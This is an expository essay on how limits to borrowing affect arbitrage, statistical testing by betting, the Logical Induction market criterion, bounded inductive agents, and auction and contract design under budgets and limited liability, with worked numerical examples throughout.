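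In some cases she even turns down a pure arbitrage. If gaps tend to close quickly, her best plan can leave her with less than she would have earned by lending her money at the riskless rate. She would never do worse than lending if she instead waited until the gap was very wide and then took the largest position that the margin rule allows. With the figures above, however, the gap would have to reach 8.33 dollars, which practically never happens, so this safe plan is worth almost nothing and her refusal is less surprising than it sounds. If the gap's volatility were only 10 cents a year, the threshold would be about 8 cents and the refusal would be more striking.

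Since she holds back, her trades may not close the gap. *Financially constrained arbitrage and cross market contagion* adds that such constraints can connect otherwise separate markets. An arbitrageur who loses money in one market has less to invest in the others, which changes prices and the ease of trading there too.

Hugonnier and Prieto (2012), in *Arbitrageurs, bubbles, and credit conditions*, show how wrong prices can last even when every trader is rational. A limit on risk forces some investors to keep part of their wealth in a riskless asset. This can produce a *bubble*, in which a share costs more than the cheapest portfolio that pays the same dividends. Suppose the share costs 100 dollars and the portfolio costs 90. A trader could sell a borrowed share, buy the portfolio and keep 10 dollars. But if the bubble grows from 10 to 25 dollars before it shrinks, she is temporarily down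 15 dollars. A trader who starts with nothing and may never have negative wealth therefore can't make this trade.

Hugonnier and Prieto therefore add arbitrageurs who own nothing but have a credit line that rises and falls with the share price. A credit line worth one share always covers the short sale of one share, because the bubble can't exceed the share's price. An arbitrageur can then spend the value of the bubble, 10 dollars in this example, without any money of her own. As the credit line grows, the bubble on the share shrinks, and it disappears in the limit of infinite credit.

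More credit brings prices closer to what the dividends are worth. But in Hugonnier and Prieto's main example, it makes the share price more volatile and can leave the other investors worse off. Those who own shares lose part of their initial wealth when the bubble shrinks.

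## Can a bettor who borrows still show that a forecast is wrong?

A forecaster says every evening that there is a 50% chance of rain the next day. A sceptic can bet against her at even money. If her forecast is correct, the bets are fair and he is unlikely to get rich, so if he does get rich, he has evidence against the forecast. Statisticians call this method *testing by betting*.

The sceptic starts with 1 dollar and chooses α, the largest chance he will accept of rejecting a correct forecast. He rejects the forecast as soon as his wealth reaches 1/α dollars, which is 20 dollars if α is 5%. Suppose it rains on 70% of days and he knows this. If he stakes the Kelly fraction, 40% of his wealth, on rain every day, the logarithm of his wealth grows by about 0.082 a day on average. He typically reaches 20 dollars after about 36 days.

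*Ville's inequality*, which Jean Ville published in 1939, justifies this threshold. If a player starts a fair game with 1 dollar and can never have less than zero, his chance of ever reaching 1/α dollars is at most α. To see why, suppose the sceptic stops betting when he has 20 dollars, and gets there with probability *p*. He has at least zero otherwise, so his average final wealth is at least 20*p*. Fair bets can't raise that average above the dollar he started with, so *p* is at most 1/20.

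A bettor's winnings don't show that a forecast is wrong if he can go into debt. With 1 dollar and unlimited credit, he could stake 19 dollars and double his stake after every loss, and he would reach 20 dollars with probability one even if the forecast were correct. Statisticians have therefore not allowed their bettors to go into debt. In Shafer and Vovk's books on the subject, a bettor loses the game as soon as his wealth becomes negative.

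A finite credit line does much less damage if the sceptic fixes it in advance. With a line of *D* dollars, he is like a bettor who starts with 1 + *D* dollars and can't borrow. That bettor must reach 20(1 + *D*) dollars, so the sceptic's net wealth must reach 20 + 19*D* dollars once the credit is subtracted. He needs 39 dollars if his credit line is 1 dollar, and 210 if it is 10.

### Borrowing after a loss

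*Testing by betting while borrowing and bargaining* (Wang, Koolen and Ramdas, 2026) studies a bettor with no fixed credit line, who may borrow before any bet, even if he has just lost everything. He bets only with the money he has in hand, so his gross wealth can't go below zero, but it isn't a fair game because it rises whenever he borrows. His net wealth is a fair game but has no lower limit. Ville's inequality therefore applies to neither.

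One way to repair the test is to raise the threshold as the bettor borrows more. He rejects the forecast when his gross wealth reaches *g*(*L*), where *L* is the total he has borrowed so far. To find a safe threshold, we can add up his chances of rejecting a correct forecast by luck. He can turn his own dollar into *g*(0) dollars with probability at most 1/*g*(0). If he loses it and borrows a tiny sum d*L*, he can turn that into *g*(*L*) with probability at most d*L*/*g*(*L*). If he loses that too, he can borrow again. Multiplying his chances of failure at every level of debt gives the probability that he never rejects the forecast:

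(1 − 1/*g*(0)) × exp(−∫ d*L*/*g*(*L*)),

where the integral runs from zero to infinity. Wang and colleagues prove that no plan of betting and borrowing does better than this, provided that the debt never shrinks and the threshold rises at least as fast as the debt. They also show that a bettor can get as close to this limit as he likes.

Suppose the threshold for rejecting the forecast is *g*(*L*) = 40(1 + 0.9625*L*)², where *L* is the number of dollars the bettor has borrowed. His own dollar gives him a 1/40 chance of a false rejection, and the integral of 1/*g*(*L*) from zero to infinity is 1/(40 × 0.9625), or about 0.026. The probability that he never rejects a correct forecast is then 0.975 × 0.974 = 0.95, as required. To reject the forecast, he needs 40 dollars if he has borrowed nothing and about 154 if he has borrowed 1 dollar. He would need 20 if nobody could borrow.

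Allowing borrowing therefore raises the threshold even for a bettor who never borrows. With a threshold of 20, bets made with his own dollar could account for the whole 5% chance of wrongly rejecting the forecast, leaving none for later loans. Wang and colleagues show that, for every threshold that depends only on total debt, if a bettor in debt can ever reject the forecast, a bettor without debt must need more than 1/α to reject it.

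The table gives some other thresholds of the same shape, each with a 5% chance of a false rejection.

| Dollars needed with no debt | After borrowing 1 dollar | After borrowing 10 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | out of reach | out of reach |
| 21 | 8,420 | 768,000 |
| 25 | 581 | 38,400 |
| 40 | 154 | 4,520 |
| 100 | 154 | 1,170 |

Much of this cost comes from leaving the debt unlimited. A bettor with a fixed credit line of 1 dollar needs 39 dollars if he hasn't used it and 40 if he has. The right to borrow more than 1 dollar raises the second figure from 40 to 154.

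If the bettor can wait and borrow after losing, a safe threshold has to grow faster than in proportion to his debt. A threshold of 20(1 + *L*) requires 20 dollars for every dollar he puts into the test, whether owned or borrowed. This works if he borrows everything before his first bet. But by borrowing in small amounts as he loses, he could raise his chance of a false rejection to about 8% with total loans of 1 dollar, 33% with 1,000 and 52% with a million. With no limit on his loans, the chance approaches 100%, because the integral of 1/(20(1 + *L*)) over *L* is infinite.

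(The sample thresholds in the paper's appendix grow too slowly. One of them is 40 + *L* + 0.12*L*², which should have a 5% chance of a false rejection. According to the paper's own formula, the chance is about 48%.)

The rule that debt never shrinks is also necessary. Suppose a bettor has 100 dollars in hand, has borrowed 1 dollar, and needs 154 to reject the forecast. If repaying the dollar reduced *L* to zero, he would have 99 dollars and need only 40, so he could reject the forecast without seeing another day's weather. The problem doesn't arise with a fixed credit line, because that test uses net wealth, which repayment doesn't change.

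The bettor could get a second chance without borrowing. If he bets with 50 cents and keeps the other 50 for later attempts, he must multiply the first 50 cents by 40 to reach 20 dollars, the same factor as turning one dollar into 40. A Kelly bettor has little use for borrowing or a reserve, since he never loses everything. In the rain example, he would need about eight more days to reach a threshold of 40 instead of 20.

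### Starting with nothing

A bettor with no money of his own must borrow to bet. His threshold can be as low as he likes while his debt is tiny, but Wang and colleagues show that it must be at least *w*/α once he has borrowed *w*. If he borrows the whole sum at once, this follows because fair bets can turn *w* dollars into *g* dollars with probability up to *w*/*g*, which must not exceed α. When α is 0.05, he therefore needs at least 20 dollars after borrowing 1, and the paper shows that he gains nothing by borrowing the dollar a cent at a time.

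The earlier threshold also works for a bettor who starts with no money. He needs 40 dollars after borrowing 1 dollar, and 154 after borrowing 2. Someone who starts with his own dollar needs the same amounts after borrowing nothing and after borrowing 1, so the strength of the evidence doesn't depend on who owned the first dollar.

### Adjusting for leverage

Wang and colleagues also propose a threshold that depends on when the bettor borrowed. Each time he borrows, they divide his wealth after the loan by his wealth before it. The threshold is 1/α times the product of these leverage ratios. If he never borrows, the product is 1, so at α = 0.05 he needs 20 dollars, the same as if borrowing were banned.

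Suppose the bettor has 1 dollar, borrows another, stakes half of the 2 dollars on rain and wins. He now has 3 dollars, but his leverage ratio is 2, so he needs 40 dollars to reject the forecast. Without the loan, the same bet would have left him with 1.50 dollars and he would have needed 20, so he is equally far from rejecting it in both cases. His adjusted wealth is always what he would have had by staking the same fractions without borrowing. Loans therefore neither help nor hurt him, and repaying them does no harm.

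The drawback appears after heavy losses. If he is down to 1 cent and borrows 99 cents, his leverage ratio is 100 and he needs 2,000 dollars, compared with about 153 under the debt-based threshold. If he has lost everything, no loan can help him, because his wealth without borrowing would stay at zero. For the same reason, someone who starts with nothing can't use this threshold.

The choice between the two thresholds therefore depends on whether the bettor is likely to need a loan after heavy losses. Suppose he stakes everything on the first day and loses, then borrows a dollar and turns it into 160. With the debt-based threshold of 154 he can reject the forecast, but with the leverage adjustment his evidence is still zero. Someone who never borrows does better with the leverage adjustment, because he needs only 20 dollars to reject the forecast instead of 40.

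A bettor's wealth can also grow without being evidence against the forecast. Suppose a bookmaker pays 2.10 dollars for every dollar on the winning side. The bettor can put half his money on rain and half on no rain, and earn 5% whatever the weather. After 62 days he would have more than 20 dollars. Wang and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the 20-dollar threshold by the growth of a riskless dollar, which raises it to about 412 dollars on day 62. They charge the same interest on the bettor's debts.

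### Borrowing against idle cash

Debt doesn't weaken the test if the bettor's net wealth stays positive, because Ville's inequality still applies to net wealth. In *Almost sure null bankruptcy of testing-by-betting strategies*, the bettor borrows only when his original strategy is sure to leave him with more than some amount ρ, and such a loan can even speed up the test.

Suppose a cautious sceptic always keeps a fraction ρ of his starting dollar in cash, say 30 cents, and bets only with the other 70. He can never have less than 30 cents, so he can borrow ρ/(1 − ρ) = 0.3/0.7, or about 43 cents, and scale up his original strategy. He now has 1 dollar at risk and 43 cents in cash to repay the loan. When the original strategy would have brought him 14.30 dollars, he has 20 after repaying the loan and can reject the forecast. When it would have brought him 20, he has about 28. If the forecast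 is correct, he eventually loses almost everything instead of keeping his 30 cents.

The bettor doesn't need the loan here, since he could bet with the 30 cents. But the paper extends the idea to more complicated strategies with no separate cash, and there too the loan magnifies both profits and losses. Statisticians usually welcome this, because money left over after testing a correct forecast doesn't help the test.

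*Almost sure null bankruptcy of testing-by-betting strategies* also shows that many good strategies lose everything in the long run if the hypothesis is correct. This *null bankruptcy* happens when the squares of the fractions staked add up to infinity, or when the bettor stakes everything and loses. For example, a bettor who stakes 1/(*n* + 1) of his wealth on toss *n* of a fair coin ends up with something, because the squares add up to about 0.64. If he stakes 1/√(*n* + 1) instead, the squares add up to infinity and his wealth approaches zero.

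This second pattern is common because bettors usually have to estimate the best stake from past results. If a coin is fair, the estimated advantage after *n* tosses is typically about 1/√*n* in size, purely by chance. Betting on this estimate uses up the bettor's wealth, although a few very lucky sequences of tosses keep the average wealth over all possible sequences at 1 dollar.

A bettor can avoid bankruptcy by betting less often, say only on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. But his 36th bet would then come on day 1,296, so he would take much longer to expose a bad forecast. A bettor who instead keeps half his money in cash also avoids bankruptcy, and his money still grows exponentially when the forecast is wrong, although it would grow to about twice as much if he held no cash. The paper does not show that every strategy that avoids bankruptcy can be improved. A strategy may keep some money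 in reserve without the bettor knowing in advance how much is safe, and he can't borrow against an amount he doesn't know.

### Unlimited winnings and any finite debt

In *Logical Induction*, traders bet against a reasoner's forecasts about mathematics. A trader exploits the market if its plausible net worth has a lower bound but no upper bound. The paper sets no fixed threshold, such as 20 dollars, and does not require traders to announce a debt limit in advance.

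In a fair game, a trader who starts with 1 dollar and can owe at most *D* has a chance of at most (1 + *D*)/(*T* + *D*) of ever reaching a net wealth of *T*. With a debt limit of 1,000 dollars, the trader has a 50% chance of reaching 1,002 dollars, but only a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching a million. For any finite debt limit, the chance approaches zero as *T* grows, so unlimited winnings are strong evidence against the prices even if the trader could borrow a great deal.

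The lower bound applies to the trader's net worth, not its cash. Suppose a trader buys 10 shares in one mathematical claim at 20 cents each and 10 shares in another at 30 cents each. A share pays a dollar if someone proves the claim. Neither claim can be proved from the axioms, but there is a proof that at least one of them is true. The trader has paid 5 dollars for shares worth at least 10 dollars in every world that is still plausible, so its net worth is at least 5 dollars. If it does this every day, after 100 days it has spent 500 dollars and received nothing, but its net worth is at least 500 dollars. *Logical Induction* counts this as exploitation, even though the shares have produced no cash to repay a lender.

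Some traders have to wait for their money to keep their debts limited. Suppose the market sells shares in a series of true claims at 80 cents each, but the proofs come more and more slowly, on days 1, 10, 100 and so on. A trader who buys one share a day has spent 80 dollars by day 100 and has seen only three proofs. In the worst plausible world, the unproved claims are false and the trader is down 77 dollars. This loss grows without limit, so the trader doesn't exploit the market. But if the trader waits for each proof before buying the next share, it never risks more than 80 cents and gains 20 cents each time. Its profits grow extremely slowly, but without limit.

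### Why repeated doubling does not count

A single run of doubling wins only 1 dollar, so a trader would have to start a new run after every win to exploit the market. Suppose the market gives each binary digit of π a 50% chance of being 1, and a trader bets on one digit a day and learns the result before the next bet. If the digits behave like coin tosses, the trader wins about half its bets, and each win adds a dollar to its profit. After *n* days it has made about *n*/2 dollars, minus any debt from its current run.

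The debts grow too. In 1,000 days we can expect about one losing run of nine or more, and nine losses cost 511 dollars, slightly more than the 500 or so the trader has won. In a million days we can expect a run of at least 19, and 19 losses cost 524,287 dollars, compared with winnings of about 500,000.

Occasionally the trader has a much longer losing run. The chance that it is more than *n* dollars in debt on day *n*, after counting its earlier profits, is at least about 1 in 3*n*. This chance shrinks as *n* grows, but the sum 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/9 + … is infinite, and losing runs far apart are independent. The trader is therefore more than *n* dollars in debt on infinitely many days *n*. Because its net worth has no lower bound, it doesn't exploit the market, even though its profits are unbounded.

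*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, informally describes the criterion as a ban on traders who can "reliably make money". Someone who read only this might well think the ban covers the doubling trader, who is always sure to win another dollar eventually.

### Giving each trader a budget

*Logical Induction* also describes an algorithm that sets prices no trader can exploit. It combines all the efficiently computable traders into one "supertrader" and sets each day's prices so that the supertrader can gain almost nothing. Such prices exist because traders must change their orders smoothly as prices change. A trader that would buy a share at 40 cents and sell it at 60 must do neither at some price in between.

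The algorithm gives each trader a budget before adding their trades together, so that one trader's losses cannot hide another's gains indefinitely. Suppose one trader has found a mistake in the prices and gains 1 dollar a day, while a foolish trader loses 2 dollars a day. Without budgets, they would together lose 1 dollar a day, and the algorithm would not correct the mistake. If a trader has a budget of 10 dollars and is already down 7 in some plausible world, it can lose only another 3 there. If its next order might lose 6, the algorithm halves the order. The foolish trader can then lose at most 10 dollars in total, which the other trader's profits soon exceed.

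But a fixed budget could stop a good trader who needs to go deeper into debt before making money. No one knows in advance how large a budget each trader needs, so the algorithm runs a copy of every trader with a budget of 1 dollar, another with 2 dollars, another with 3 dollars and so on. It divides the trades of trader *k*'s copy with budget *b* by 2^(*k* + *b*), so that copy can lose at most *b*/2^(*k* + *b*) dollars. These maximum losses add up to exactly 2 dollars across all traders and budgets.

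The supertrader can therefore never be down more than 2 dollars, even though it includes traders with arbitrarily large debts. The algorithm also limits the supertrader's gain on day *n* to at most 1/2ⁿ dollars, so its total gain never exceeds 1 dollar. If one of the original traders exploited the market, its copies with large enough budgets would make unlimited profits. The other copies could not lose enough to cancel those profits, so the supertrader would gain more than 1 dollar, which the algorithm prevents. So no trader can exploit these prices.

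The scaling makes the algorithm slow to respond to traders who need a lot of credit. Suppose the first trader on the list is never down by as much as 1 dollar. All its copies then trade freely, with a combined weight of 1/2. The other traders can lose at most 1 dollar between them and the supertrader can gain at most 1, so this trader can never make more than 4 dollars. If it can be down by almost 10 dollars, only its copies with budgets of at least 10 are sure to trade freely. Their combined weight is 1/1,024, and by the same reasoning the limit on the trader's gains rises to about 3,060 dollars. If it can be down by almost 20, the limit is about 3 million. Each extra dollar of debt roughly doubles what a trader might make before the prices have to change. The criterion treats all finite debts alike, but a large debt can delay the correction of a mistake for a very long time.

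### Paying hypotheses an allowance

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) apply similar ideas to an agent that makes decisions. In each round the agent chooses one option and receives a reward between 0 and 1, but it never learns what rewards the other options would have given. For example, it may have to choose between a certain reward of 0.6 and a reward equal to a distant binary digit of π that it can't calculate in time.

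The agent considers many hypotheses, each consisting of a recommended option and a promised reward. Oesterheld and colleagues call the agent rational if it meets two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis's promised rewards keep exceeding the agent's estimates, the agent must either accept the promises from some point on or have good evidence against the hypothesis. To get this evidence, the agent must follow the hypothesis's recommendations in some rounds and find that the rewards fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

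These conditions don't involve wealth, but the algorithm that satisfies them does. In each round it holds an auction, and every hypothesis bids the smaller of its promised reward and its wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. A hypothesis that promises 0.6 and delivers 0.6 breaks even, while one that promises 1 and delivers nothing loses its bid.

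No hypothesis can go into debt, so the winning bids can exceed the rewards only by as much money as the hypotheses have been given. If hypotheses could borrow without limit, one that always promised 1 and delivered 0 could win every auction.

However, if a hypothesis could never get more money, a few bad results might exclude it for ever. The algorithm therefore pays each hypothesis an allowance. The total paid per round shrinks towards zero, so the agent's average overestimate does too, but each hypothesis eventually receives more than any fixed amount. An allowance of 1/*t* in round *t* has both properties, and adds up to about 14.4 over the first million rounds.

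Suppose a hypothesis with this allowance always promises 1 and delivers 0, and its only rival offers a sure 0.6. Once the rival has enough money to bid, the first hypothesis has to pay more than 0.6 for each win, so it can win only about once for every 0.6 of allowance it receives. In a million rounds it wins a little over 20 times. The agent loses 0.6 each time, or about 13 in total, a tiny part of the 600,000 it could have earned.

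The larger budgets in *Logical Induction* also let a good strategy recover from a bad start. But there the algorithm can run all the copies at once, whereas an agent that can choose only one option gives up a real reward whenever it tests a bad hypothesis. The agent therefore has to limit these tests, and a shrinking allowance does this.

Suppose another hypothesis recommends a gamble that pays 1 with 70% probability and nothing otherwise. The hypothesis starts with a wealth of 1 and promises 0.65. If the first gamble loses, which happens 30% of the time, the hypothesis has only 0.35 left and can't outbid the sure 0.6. Without an allowance, the agent would then take 0.6 forever and never learn that it could average 0.7.

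## What do auctions and contracts lose when people cannot go into debt?

Auction theorists usually assume that bidders have *quasilinear utility*. A bidder who pays *p* for something worth *v* to her is then better off by *v* − *p*, however large *p* is. This assumes that every dollar matters equally to her and that she can pay any price. If she has 40 dollars and pays 60 for something worth 100, her gain is 40, even though she is 20 dollars short. Demski suspected that many ideas in mechanism design depend on this assumption.

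In a *second-price auction*, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bulow and Roberts (1989) explain why a bidder should bid exactly what the item is worth to her. If she bids less, she may lose an item she could have bought for less than it is worth to her, and if she bids more, she may have to pay more than that. The item therefore goes to whoever values it most.

Suppose Clara values a bicycle at 100 dollars but has only 40, while David values it at 60 and has 60. With unlimited credit, Clara would win and pay 60. Without credit she can bid only 40, so David gets the bicycle for 40. He won't resell it to her, because he wants at least 60 dollars and she has only 40. The outcome is therefore *Pareto optimal*, meaning no trade they can afford would make someone better off and nobody worse off.

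Bidders in this auction still have a simple best strategy of bidding the lower of their value and their budget. In *Multi-unit auctions with budget limits*, Dobzinski, Lavi and Nisan (2012) show that for one item and two bidders with known, unequal budgets, this is essentially the only truthful and Pareto-optimal auction in which nobody overpays and the seller doesn't pay out money. With a loan of 20 dollars, Clara would get the bicycle. She can repay the loan if she needs the bicycle for a delivery job that will earn her 100 dollars, but if she only enjoys riding it, she needs other income.

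Some theorists accept that bidders have budgets and change how they measure an auction's success. *Efficiency Guarantees in Auctions with Budgets* (2013) counts each bidder's value only up to her budget, so the bicycle is worth 40 with Clara and 60 with David. When several units are for sale and budgets are public, a truthful auction can guarantee at least half of the highest possible total on this measure, but none can guarantee more than three quarters.

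### Two units and a secret budget

Budgets cause more trouble when bidders can buy several units. Dobzinski and colleagues study the *clinching auction*, invented by the economist Lawrence Ausubel. As the price rises, each bidder asks for as many units as he can afford. Whenever the other bidders together want fewer units than are left, he buys the difference at the current price.

Suppose two bidders with budgets of 100 and 140 dollars compete for two units that they both value very highly. Once the price passes 50 dollars per unit, the poorer bidder can't afford both, so the richer one buys a unit for 50 and has 90 left. They compete for the second unit until the price reaches 90, when the richer bidder drops out and the poorer one buys it.

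If the poorer bidder claims to have 110 dollars, the richer bidder has to pay 55 for the first unit. That leaves the richer bidder with only 85, so the poorer one gets the second unit for 85 instead of the 90 he would pay if he told the truth. Claiming 138 would lower the price to 71. Nobody discovers either lie, because he can pay these prices. But if he claims more than 210, he wins both units and owes 210, which he doesn't have.

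Dobzinski and colleagues prove that no auction for two or more identical units can meet all of these conditions when budgets are private:

- The auction doesn't use chance.
- Each bidder does best by reporting her value and budget truthfully, whatever the others do.
- No bidder pays more than her budget, or more than her units are worth to her.
- The auctioneer doesn't pay out money overall.
- The outcome is always Pareto optimal.

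The proof first shows that for two bidders with public budgets, the clinching auction is the only one that meets the conditions, apart from ties and a few special pairs of budgets. An auction that met them for private budgets would also meet them for public ones, so it would have to be the clinching auction. But in that auction, a bidder whose budget is private can gain by lying about it.

Theorists have found auctions that work when the conditions are relaxed. The clinching auction works for any number of bidders if their budgets are public, and other auctions work if each bidder wants only one unit. *Incentive Compatible Budget Elicitation in Multi-unit Auctions* (2009) gives a randomised auction that works with private budgets if the seller can divide the good as finely as she likes. Bidders in the divisible version of the clinching auction never gain by understating their budgets, so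 the seller only has to deter exaggeration. If a bidder claims to have 100 dollars and owes 60, she can charge him 100 dollars with probability 60% and otherwise nothing. A bidder who exaggerates then risks a bill that he can't pay. The economist Baisa gets a Pareto-efficient result without such a lottery, but truthful bidding is no longer best against every strategy of the other bidders.

The seller can also avoid the problem by paying the loser. If she gives Clara the bicycle for free and pays David the 100 dollars it is worth to Clara, both bidders gain 100 dollars. David would gain only 60 dollars by winning the bicycle, so he has no reason to exaggerate how much he values it. The bidders need no money, but the seller gives up the bicycle and 100 dollars.

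Dobzinski and colleagues point out that theorists already knew how to combine truthfulness with Pareto optimality when budgets are zero or infinite. In the paper's setting, the difficulty arises because the seller doesn't know the budgets, so a limit on what people can pay does less harm when everyone knows it.

### Betting on the other bidder

Bidders usually gain something from private information. Suppose a seller has two identical items, one for each of two bidders, and each bidder values an item at either 100 or 110 dollars with equal probability. If she charges 110, she loses half her sales on average. She earns more by charging 100, but then a high-value bidder gains 10 dollars.

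Crémer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, showed that a seller can often take these gains too when the bidders' values are correlated. Their paper concerns a single item, but two items make the idea easier to follow. Suppose a low-value bidder thinks that the other bidder is low with probability 0.51, and a high-value bidder thinks so with probability 0.49. The seller asks both for their values and charges them what they report. To stop high bidders from reporting "low", she attaches a bet to that report, which pays 245 dollars if the other bidder reports "low" and costs 255 if he reports "high". If the other bidder is honest, the bet is worth

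0.51 × 245 − 0.49 × 255 = 0 to a low bidder, and

0.49 × 245 − 0.51 × 255 = −10 to a high bidder.

On average, the bet costs an honest low bidder nothing, but it costs a high bidder who pretends to be low the 10 dollars he saves on the price. The bidders therefore have no reason to lie, and the seller's average revenue rises from 200 to 210 dollars. The seller needs money as well, because when both bidders are low she collects 200 dollars for the items but owes 490 dollars on the bets.

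The stakes depend on how much the beliefs differ. If an honest bidder expects to win the bet with probability *p*, a liar expects to win it with probability *p* − *d*, and lying would save him *g* dollars, the bet has to pay *g*(1 − *p*)/*d* if the bidder wins and cost him *gp*/*d* if he loses. Halving *d* roughly doubles the stakes. Danau and Vinella (2016), in *On the optimal use of correlated information in contractual design*, give an equivalent formula for a buyer who doesn't know a producer's costs. The last column of the table shows what the seller earns if no bidder can lose more than 100 dollars on a bet.

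| Belief that the other is low (low bidder, high bidder) | Bet pays | Bet costs | Average revenue, no limit | Average revenue, limit of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.40 | 20 | 30 | 210 | 210 |
| 0.51, 0.49 | 245 | 255 | 210 | 203.92 |
| 0.505, 0.495 | 495 | 505 | 210 | 201.98 |
| 0.501, 0.499 | 2,495 | 2,505 | 210 | 200.40 |
| 0.50, 0.50 | no bet works | no bet works | 200 | 200 |

Without a limit on debt, any correlation, however slight, is worth 10 dollars to the seller, but this value drops to zero when there is no correlation at all. As with doubling, each case needs only a finite sum, but no single sum is enough for every case.

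When there are more than two possible values, the method works if no bidder's beliefs are a weighted average of the beliefs he would have with other values. If a middling bidder's beliefs lie exactly halfway between those of a low and a high bidder, a bet that is fair to him can't be unfavourable to both of them, so it can't stop both from imitating him. According to *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (2018), almost all sets of beliefs meet the condition. This result puzzles theorists because it implies that private information is often worth nothing to the people who have it. With infinitely many possible values, the seller may have to leave each bidder a small gain, but *Detectability, Duality, and Surplus Extraction* (2019) explains that she can make it as small as she likes.

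Unlimited debt is only one of the assumptions that make this possible. *Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling* (2014) reports that critics blame risk neutrality and the assumption that the seller and the bidders know the exact probabilities. Both matter more as the stakes rise. If a low bidder's true belief is 0.50 instead of 0.51, the 245-dollar bet loses him 5 dollars on average, and he may prefer not to take part. Even with the right belief, a bidder with logarithmic utility and 1,000 dollars would dislike the bet as much as a sure loss of 32 dollars. The seller would have to compensate every low bidder for the risk to get 10 dollars more from every high one.

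### Limiting what a bidder can lose

A limit on losses removes the sudden jump in the table. If the seller has to cut the 255-dollar penalty to 100 dollars, the bet costs a dishonest high bidder only 3.92 dollars. The seller can then charge high bidders at most 103.92 dollars, and this maximum falls towards 100 as the beliefs get closer.

In *Extraction of the Surplus in Standard Auctions* (2003), Amarante credits Robert's *Continuity in auction design* (1991) with showing that full extraction fails when bidders have limited liability or dislike risk. But full extraction can still be possible if the liability limit is high enough, as the first row of the table shows. Danau and Vinella describe a similar condition for the producer with hidden costs. Under suitable assumptions about those costs, the buyer can still get the ideal outcome if the necessary penalty does not exceed the most the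 producer can lose.

*Contractual Design with Correlated Information under Limited Liability* (Demougin and Garvie, 1991) compares two limits on the producer's liability in this kind of contract. Under the first, the producer may lose money but never has to pay the buyer. A builder who spends 100 dollars on materials can still lose that 100 if the buyer pays him nothing, so she can penalise him by withholding payment. If she later sees a signal that depends strongly enough on his costs, she can get the ideal outcome and leave him no gain from his private information.

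Under the second limit, the producer's profit can never be negative. Demougin and Garvie find that this limit prevents the ideal outcome however informative the signal is. A bet that can't lose money is fair only if it never wins any either, so the buyer has nothing to threaten the producer with. More informative signals still increase output and welfare.

### Paying for effort that nobody sees

An employer who can't observe effort has to base pay on results. Holmström (2016), in *Pay for Performance and Beyond*, notes that a rental agreement solves the problem if the worker is indifferent to risk. The worker pays a fixed rent and keeps everything he produces, so he works as hard as is worthwhile, but he has to pay the rent even in bad years.

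Sappington's *Limited Liability Contracts* gives an example, restated here in dollars. A farmer signs a contract with a landowner and then learns whether the year will be good or bad. Both are equally likely. In a bad year, the best harvest is worth 500 dollars and costs him 250 in effort. In a good year, it is worth 2,000 and costs him 1,000. The average surplus is 625 dollars, so the owner charges that as rent. The farmer gains 375 in a good year and loses 375 in a bad one.

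If the farmer can't lose money, the owner has to pay for the harvest instead. Suppose she pays 250 dollars for a bad-year harvest worth 500 dollars. In a good year, the farmer could produce that same harvest for 62.50 dollars and keep about 188, so she must let him gain at least that much to get him to produce 2,000 dollars' worth. She therefore asks for a harvest worth only 286 dollars in a bad year, which reduces his good-year gain to 61 dollars. On average, the owner gets 571 dollars, the farmer gets 31, and 23 dollars of surplus is lost. In general, Sappington finds that output is efficient only in the most productive state and perhaps in some very unproductive ones.

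A bonus can replace the threat of a loss, but it costs the employer more. *Incentive Contracting under Limited Liability* (Park 1995) studies such schemes for cases where a rental contract is impossible. Suppose effort costs a worker 10 dollars and raises the chance of success from 50% to 75%. An employer could pay him 20 for success and charge him 20 for failure, which on average just covers his effort. If she can't charge him for failure, she has to pay 40 for success, and he gains 20 on average after the cost of his effort. The effort benefits the two of them together if success is worth more than 40 dollars to the employer, but she will pay for it only if success is worth more than 120. The original contract would work if the worker could put down a deposit of 20 dollars.

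Rent and deposits expose workers to risk, so they suit risk-averse workers less well. James Mirrlees, whom Holmström (2018) credits with the first general study of hidden effort, found that an employer can sometimes get close to the ideal outcome with a flat wage and a rare but very large penalty. Suppose output equals effort plus normally distributed luck, and the last bit of effort lowers the worker's utility by 1 unit per standard deviation of extra output. If the employer punishes output more than two standard deviations below the expected level, she punishes an honest worker one time in 44. The penalty has to be 18.5 units, which lowers the worker's utility by 0.42 units on average. If she punishes only output more than five standard deviations below, she punishes an honest worker one time in 3.5 million. The penalty then has to be about 673,000 units, but it lowers the worker's utility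 by only 0.19 units on average.

As the threshold falls, the average cost approaches zero and the penalty grows without limit. If the largest possible penalty is 226 units, the employer can lower the threshold only to three standard deviations, where the average cost is 0.30. These penalties don't always require debt, because a worker with logarithmic utility can lose any number of units of utility before her wealth reaches zero. A worker with exponential utility would have to go further into debt as the penalty grew.

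Robert Innes examined the opposite case in 1990, in which an entrepreneur is indifferent to risk but can't lose more than the firm earns. If the investors' share may never fall when earnings rise, the best contract is ordinary debt. An entrepreneur who owes 60 dollars keeps nothing if the firm earns 40, and keeps 30 if it earns 90. Investors can't punish poor results by taking more than the firm earns, so they take everything up to 60 and let him keep the rest. He still has less reason to work hard than a sole owner, because the investors get part of the benefit of his work whenever the firm might earn less than 60.

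### How much money is enough?

Many mechanisms require participants to have only modest sums. In a second-price auction, Clara never needs more than the 100 dollars the bicycle is worth to her, however rich the other bidders are. A bidder also never pays more than her purchases are worth to her in the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which extends the second-price auction to many items by charging each bidder for the value the other bidders lose because of her purchases. Sappington's farmer needs 375 dollars to cover his loss in a bad year. These sums can still be large compared with someone's wealth, as when Clara bids for a house, but they are finite and easy to calculate in advance.

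Crémer and McLean's bidders must be able to pay much more, because they break even only on average and can lose far more than the item is worth. *Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling* suggests that critics should focus on the assumption that bidders can cover such losses, and on how precisely they know the probabilities. Demski's claim is therefore right about a seller who wants to exploit every correlation, however small, and about Mirrlees's penalties when utility is exponential, but wrong about an ordinary auction, which needs bidders who can pay what they bid.

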